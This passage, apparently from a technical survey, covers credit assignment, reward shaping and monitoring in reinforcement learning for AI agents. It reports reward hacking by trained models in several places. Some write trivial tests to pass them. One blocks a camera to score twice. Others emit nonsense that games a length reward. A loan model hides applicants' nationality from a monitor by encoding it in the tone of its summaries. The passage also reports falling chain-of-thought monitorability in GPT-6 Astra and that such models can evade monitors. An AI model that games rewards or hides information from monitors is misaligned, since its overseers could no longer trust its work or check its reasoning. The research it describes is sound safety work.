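An accurate prediction may not identify a cause. Suppose the agent reads about airport parking mostly on complicated trips, which fail more often. A critic given only the current page will lower its predicted chance of success when the parking page appears. That prediction is accurate, but skipping the page wouldn't prevent any failures. A perfect critic given the whole run so far would already have lowered its prediction when the complicated request came in, so the parking page would get no blame.

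A critic's score can measure a real effect if the critic is accurate and has seen everything the agent saw. Tests by Kazemnejad and colleagues give auditors good reason to doubt that critics are accurate. An auditor could compare a critic's scores with real continuations on a sample of steps, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did, before citing the scores as evidence of what caused a failure.

A written explanation from a language model needs checking too. In HCAPO, another 2026 method, a language model reads the finished run and generates alternatives to each turn. Zhang points out that knowing how a run ended isn't enough to separate luck from a step's contribution. If the last room sold while the agent was comparing prices, the model may well mark the comparison as a mistake, even though it was reasonable.

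An auditor who wants to assign fault has to ask what the agent could have known. Zhang distinguishes three cases: the agent chose poorly despite having enough information, it lacked information that no available action could have provided, or it made a sensible attempt to gather information that turned out badly. Most current credit assignment methods use only the outcome and treat all three alike.

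Zhang proposes a reporting form, the CA-ID Card, to keep claims in line with their evidence. The table shows the card filled in for the invented rerun of step 7.

| Field | Entry for step 7 |
|---|---|
| Unit and comparison | One turn; wrong hotel date against right date |
| State before the step | The agent's saved internal state and a saved copy of the hotel site |
| Source of the comparison | Real reruns from the restored state |
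| Rest of the run | Same policy, ten-step limit and grader; fresh random numbers |
| Support and uncertainty | 100 runs per date; right date succeeds in 90%, give or take 6 points |
| Use in training | None, or how the credit enters the update |

Independent authors and reviewers haven't yet tried the card, and Zhang says it is neither a causal guarantee nor a safety certificate. But it covers information that papers often omit. Of the 42 papers Zhang audited, 39 tested what their credit mechanism contributed by removing or changing it, but 21 gave no measure of uncertainty and only 10 repeated the training.

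### How exact a replay has to be

Restoring $z$ is difficult even when the model only writes text. Most studies feed the existing text back into the model and assume that this restores its earlier state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared this with resuming from the model's cache, the intermediate results it saved while writing.

The two differ because of rounding. The order in which a processor adds up numbers depends on how many requests it is handling and how it has divided the text, and a different order gives a slightly different total. This rarely matters, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs.

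Matteson looked at near-ties between tokens in solutions to school maths problems. At each one, the program replaced the chosen token with the runner-up, sampled four continuations of each version, and took the difference in success rates as the token's credit. It did this twice from the saved cache and once from re-fed text. The main test covered 636 tokens whose credit was nonzero in at least one pass. Re-feeding changed the credit's sign (positive, negative or zero) for 33.8% of them. The second pass from the cache, which was meant to be identical to the first, changed it for 15.1%. Over six set-ups and three models, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points to the disagreement.

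Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative value. With four continuations, a single different result can cause such a change because it moves the estimate by 0.25. Re-feeding turned a helpful token into a harmful one, or the reverse, in 3.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% between the two cache passes. The errors were also close to zero on average, so a training method that averages over many tokens should lose little.

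The results are less reliable for an auditor who wants to identify the decisive tokens. Matteson listed the tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. The lists from re-fed text and from the cache shared between 34% and 90% of the tokens that appeared on either, and even two lists from the cache shared only 63% to 96%. When Matteson switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all three passes gave identical credit for all 395 tokens tested. Where such software can't be used, Matteson recommends resuming from the cache, and in any case repeating identical branches and reporting how often they disagree.

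In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), six small models each wrote 30 tokens with a cache and then again with everything recomputed from the text, and the output was the same every time. But these models always chose the most likely token, and the test didn't single out near-ties. When Matteson started from near-ties and had the model write 32 tokens, again always choosing the most likely one, the text diverged in 22.8% of cases after re-feeding. Both results fit the view that text determines the state of an ordinary model up to rounding.

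### Tool effects that nobody logged

Restoring the model's cache, however carefully, does not restore the state of a hotel site. Suppose the agent clicks "check availability", and the site holds the last room for 15 minutes without displaying a message. The agent compares prices elsewhere, returns in a new session and finds the hotel full. The transcript looks like a sensible search followed by bad luck, although the agent's own click caused the problem. If the auditor feeds the transcript back into the model a day later, the hold will have expired and the booking may go through.

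Zhang lists many ordinary sources of this problem. Services fail or limit the number of requests, site operators show different versions of a page to different visitors, and an agent sees the results of its database queries but not the database itself. A developer who trains in a sandbox can save and restore the whole environment, though each reset may take seconds to minutes. On a live site, some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Of the 42 audited papers, 19 proposed ways to cope with limited replay.

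Randomisation also helps an auditor who has no access to the hotel's server. If the agent sometimes skips the availability check at random, with a probability that the developer records, the auditor can compare runs with and without the check. Some travellers will get the worse choice because the check was skipped. The auditor learns the average effect over many trips, but not what happened on any particular trip.

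### Reasoning without words

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, which an auditor with access can at least read. Some newer designs do part of the computation in vectors, which are lists of numbers with no direct translation into words. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), the model computes each new token from the previous token and a hidden vector that it passes along with that token. The transcript contains only the tokens, so feeding it back in the usual way doesn't restore the model's state.

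Running the model through the text again, one token at a time, restores the cache. A faster approximation, which processes the whole text three times, brought the cache to within about 1.2% of the original, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. The remaining differences, about one in every 830 tokens, could matter in a long run.

An auditor with the model can therefore still carry out Zhang's restored comparison, which requires the same state but not an understanding of it. The auditor can measure what happens when the agent pays by voucher, even without being able to read why it chose the voucher. An outsider with only the transcript can't measure the effect or read the reason.

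Episode scores can train a model that does part of its reasoning in vectors, even if no one reads those vectors. ES uses only the final score. GRPO works as long as the model samples visible tokens with known probabilities, because the gradient passes back through the vectors that produced them. A process reward model that scores written steps can't score the reasoning done in vectors, because it contains no text. A critic could take the vectors as input, but no person could interpret the steps it scored.

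### OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra

Written reasoning is a good record of how a model reached its answer only if the reasoning isn't graded during training. If a grader scores the chain of thought, the model learns to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it is accurate. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, including its evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor.

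Under GRPO, the reasoning tokens get the same advantage as the answer, so training makes whatever reasoning came before a high score more likely, even when graders never see that reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. In Zhang's terms, this is predictive evidence. A monitor that reads the reasoning and correctly flags a double reservation has caught the behaviour, which is valuable, but hasn't established what caused it. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the largest scales then in use didn't seem to reduce monitorability by much.

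The findings were worse for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths. According to a passage of the card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

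OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Even if there are fewer violations, monitors are less likely to catch those that remain if the model's reasoning reveals less.

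The cause of the decrease is unclear. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a looped design, in which the model passes its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, but they didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI would have to train comparable models that differ in only one respect to find out whether the architecture, the training or something else was responsible, and an outside auditor can't make that comparison from published reports.

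## Shaping behaviour through episode scores and step scores

A developer can try to influence what an agent learns by changing its rewards. The developer of the booking agent may want it to stop reserving two rooms, or to learn faster by earning some reward before the trip is complete. Reward shaping means adding rewards to the task's own. The agent learns from the added rewards just as it learns from the task's reward, so a poorly chosen bonus can teach it behaviour the developer never wanted.

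### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a way to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The trainer assigns each state a potential, $\Phi(s)$, usually a guess at how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. Here is a four-step version of the booking task with invented potentials and $\gamma = 1$:

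| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Try a hotel that turns out to be full | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Reserve a room elsewhere | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Send the itinerary, which ends the run | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The added rewards sum to −0.2. Each potential in the middle of the run appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

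$$\sum_{t=0}^{3}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_4) - \Phi(s_0) = 0 - 0.2$$

The finished state has a potential of 0 whether or not the trip succeeded, so shaping adds the same total of −0.2 to every run from this start, even one that wanders for 50 steps and fails. This lowers every policy's expected score by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. With discounting, the discounted total of the shaping rewards is also $-\Phi(s_0)$. This argument proves the guarantee for tasks that end, even if the agent cannot see the full state.

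The final potential must be zero. If a run that stopped after reserving the room kept its potential of 0.8, the agent would gain 0.6 from shaping without completing a trip.

A method that uses only episode scores gains nothing from potentials. GRPO subtracts the group's average score and ES standardises its scores, so the −0.2 cancels out and the updates do not change.

Step-level methods can learn faster because they use the added rewards one at a time. If the potentials are the policy's true chances of success, the agent in the failed ten-step booking immediately gets −0.15 at step 3 and −0.6 at step 7, which are the advantages calculated earlier.

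Trainers rarely know the true values in advance, but a rough guess also helps. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential. In the four-state chain that illustrated temporal-difference learning, the value of state A started at 0 and took ten runs to pass 0.8. A potential of 0.8 in all four states has the same effect as starting their values at 0.8, and a bad guess likewise gives the learner a bad start.

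*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also gives a converse. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal unless the trainer can assume more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies.

The guarantee also limits what a developer can do with potentials. If reserving two rooms raises the chance of a successful trip, the best policy will still reserve two rooms after any amount of potential-based shaping. To discourage the habit, the developer has to change what the task rewards. Inferring rewards from behaviour is also difficult because different reward functions can have the same best policy, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* point out. An auditor therefore can't tell from even a perfectly trained agent's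 actions which reward function its developer used.

### A bonus for apparent progress

Suppose the developer skips the potentials and gives the agent 0.1 each time it reaches the payment page. With a limit of 50 steps, an agent that alternates between the payment page and the previous page can arrive 25 times and earn 2.5. Completing the trip earns 1, so the agent scores higher by alternating between the two pages.

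With a potential of 0.1 on the payment page, the agent would gain 0.1 on arrival and lose 0.1 on leaving, so a full circle would earn nothing. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that were not based on a potential. Scoring whole episodes doesn't help. The 2.5 is part of the episode's total, so ES and GRPO would both favour the agent that goes in circles.

### Adding up step scores

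Process reward models can cause the same problem. If the trainer adds up their scores, each extra step that looks good raises the total. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues found in *Stop Summation* (2025) that adding up the scores quickly ruined the training of language models on maths problems.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. Let $r_t$ be the score of step $t$ in a solution of $n$ steps, and let $w$ be the step with the lowest score. The credit for step $t$ is

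$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it. Consider a solution with three sensible preparatory steps and then an error:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Choose a method | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
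| List what to calculate | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Make an algebra mistake | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Build on the mistake | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores encourages the model to restate the problem and discourages it from attempting a solution. The model could raise its total from 1.5 to 2.4 by stopping after the third step. Taking the minimum step score penalises the whole attempt up to the mistake, much as checking only the final answer would.

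The implementation uses a smooth version of this rule. It multiplies each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_t/T}$, with the temperature $T$ set to 0.1, and then sums as usual. In the example, the algebra mistake gets 95% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules, the sum and the minimum, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Summing made training collapse at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With the minimum, training on process scores alone raised accuracy to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers. On one of the benchmarks, it reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many steps.

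Combining process scores with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave the highest average accuracy, 53.3%. This was five points higher than with answer checks alone, but almost all of the lead came from one competition exam, on which accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 0.6 points. On two other models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points, with gains on most of the benchmarks.

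Taking the minimum delayed gaming but did not prevent it. In the run trained on process scores alone, the scores kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows. Taking the minimum probably contributes too, because another step can lower it but never raise it, so one harmless sentence is a safe answer.

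Comparing each step with the average step score of the other answers caused a different error. It penalised answers with more steps, so the model learned to put its whole answer into one step, and the process reward model no longer had separate steps to score.

### Approving steps in advance

Critics, repeated continuations and GRPO all use later results to credit earlier steps. In *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that this may be a mistake for very capable agents, because an agent could learn a plan that scores well for reasons its overseer doesn't understand. They propose rewarding each step according to an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be, and never according to its later results.

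MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training looks for the policy that maximises, at each step,

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't appear, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma = 0$. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step in them.

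MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an unwanted strategy that requires a combination of at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal model of training to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent does not.

One experiment asked a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get 0.9, and the code passes half of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, so it credits writing thorough tests with 1.4 and writing trivial ones with 1.9. MONA credits test-writing with 0.9 in both cases,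 so training favours neither kind, and how thorough the tests are depends partly on the model's existing habits.

In ten training runs of each method, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write trivial tests. They earned more measured reward than models trained with MONA, but their code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

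Their camera experiment uses longer episodes. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so an honest agent scores once. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent can get both boxes into the hole and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the training results that the MONA team released:

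| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

This test was favourable because the approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. Few overseers of a real task will have such a value function.

A third experiment shows how a multi-step hack can get past a monitor. The model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. In this invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while whether cash flow was positive or negative predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, although the monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had conveyed nationality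 through the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. The decisions of the model trained with MONA did not depend on nationality.

The model may have hidden the information for reasons other than the monitor's penalty. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

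### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good plan that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The agent also learns the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer wrongly believes that overnight flights ruin trips, the agent will avoid them, and successful trips will not correct this unless someone changes the approval. For these reasons, and because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

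MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. It could also flatter the overseer or exaggerate the merits of a step. Trainers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge accurately. MONA also removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks, so an agent that learned a tendency towards one in earlier training may still attempt it.

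The approval must also be independent of results. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision from it. The hack came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. The need for independence rules out the easiest sources of step scores, including learned critics and labels from sampled continuations. Step scores can still come from human judgements or from models trained to imitate them.

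Heath tested whether a learned model could provide the approval in the camera task. Two classifiers estimated how likely each step was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run the agent never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once.

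A compromise is to count a few steps of real reward before relying on approval. In the camera task, counting more steps compensated for inaccurate approval but also made the agent more likely to learn to block the camera.

### Short answers and nonsense

Agents can also game a score for a whole episode. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions briefly, using the reward

$$R = -\,|\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)|$$

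where $y$ is the model's answer, $s$ is the shortest correct answer, and len counts characters. For "Name one primary color", the reference answer is "Red". "Red" scores 0, which is the maximum, and "Blue" scores −1. But "%#&" also scores 0, because the formula ignores meaning.

In some GRPO runs, the model exploited this by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. This happened with no penalty for moving away from the original model and with a weak penalty of 0.01, but a penalty of 0.0167 or more prevented it. Qiu and colleagues saw no nonsense from ES, even though it had no penalty and its average reward was about as high as GRPO's. They ran each setting only four times, on one model and one task.

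They suggest that ES is less likely to exploit flaws in the reward because it moves towards parameters whose neighbours also score well, and a solution that exploits a flaw may stop scoring well when the parameters change slightly. They also point out that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it more chances to find a nonsense symbol that scores well. More generally, they propose that noise in the parameters smooths out a jagged reward, but say that direct evidence for this is still missing.

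Later work by Hoy and colleagues partly supports the idea about neighbours. They moved the original model's parameters in the direction each method had found. Accuracy rose within a short distance along GRPO's direction and fell soon after the trained model's position. It changed gradually over a much longer distance along ES's direction, so the ES solution seems to tolerate changes in its parameters.

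Other results in the same paper weaken the claim that ES finds a different kind of solution. Models halfway between the ES and GRPO solutions performed about as well as either, and accuracy didn't drop at other points between them. The GRPO training that had a smaller effect on other tasks, described earlier, also included no penalty for moving away from the original model. However, Hoy and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and didn't test a reward that the model could easily game.

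Behaviour that survives small changes to a model's parameters isn't necessarily honest, either. A habit of writing trivial tests, for example, might well survive them. The difference in sampling may be the simpler explanation. Under GRPO, a nonsense symbol with a probability of 1% will turn up about once in every 100 samples. ES variants don't sample their tokens, so the symbol appears only if the noise makes it the most likely token. If this is the reason, ES should game a reward as readily as GRPO when the model's most likely answer already exploits it. Neither group tested such a case.

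### Shaping with results alone

Developers sometimes can't score steps, for example because the agent does part of its reasoning in vectors rather than text. Even with complete text logs, they may not be able to tell whether a step helped or harmed, as Zhang showed. They can still influence behaviour by changing what they measure at the end of an episode and which episodes they train on.

The most direct method is to check the final state more thoroughly. Counting reservations at the end won't catch the agent that reserves two rooms and cancels one, because only one is left. Checking the traveller's card statement would reveal a cancellation fee, but if the hotel doesn't charge one, the habit won't show up there and the agent can keep it.

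Training against a faulty check can also make behaviour worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train a model against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Over 320 sampled answers per run, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so the experiment shows how quickly GRPO can amplify an exploit, but not how often it discovers one.

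Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they doubled the weight of the process scores in a run that also used answer checks. Long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer checker, and training collapsed within five updates. Marking repetitive answers as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

A penalty on length or cost lowers the score for some steps that don't affect an outcome check, such as the needless reading about airport parking. Suppose the booking agent scores 1 for success and loses 0.01 per step. If four runs all succeed, two in nine steps and two in ten, they score 0.91, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so their advantages are $+1, +1, -1, -1$, the same as if two runs had succeeded and two had failed with no penalty. Even a small penalty can therefore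 have a strong effect once the agent usually succeeds.

The penalty can remove useful steps as well as wasted ones. If double-checking the hotel date saves one trip in 200, it adds 0.005 to the expected score but incurs a 0.01 penalty, so the agent scores higher on average by skipping it. A penalty of 0.1 per step would be worse still. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time in ten steps would average $0.75 - 1 = -0.25$, while giving up after one step would score −0.1.

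Developers can also choose training tasks in which an unwanted habit causes failure. If many practice trips have a budget that covers only one non-refundable room, reserving two will lower the score without anyone inspecting the steps. The agent may still learn to reserve two rooms whenever cancellation is free.

Training on one task can also change behaviour on others. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model with ES on arithmetic puzzles and then maths, its accuracy on chemistry questions rose from 63% to about 69% before any chemistry training. Later training on reading comprehension lowered its average accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles from 72.7% to 64.9%, with large differences between runs. With GRPO, accuracy on the puzzles stayed at about 70.5%.

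Finally, a developer can divide the task between separately trained policies, one that books the flight and another that books the hotel, each with its own final check. A wrong hotel date then lowers only the hotel policy's score, and the developer can inspect the flight booking before the hotel is booked, even if the steps that led to it are hidden. The final checks still don't control the steps within each half or how the halves fit together. If the flight policy's score depends only on price and a valid ticket, it will choose an overnight flight whenever that is cheaper, even if the hotel policy then makes more mistakes.

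The developer could fix this by including the success of the whole trip in the flight policy's score. But training would then reward the flight policy for anything it passes on that leads the hotel policy to a higher score, whether or not the developer would approve. The loan experiment with the frozen copy was set up this way, and the first model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone.
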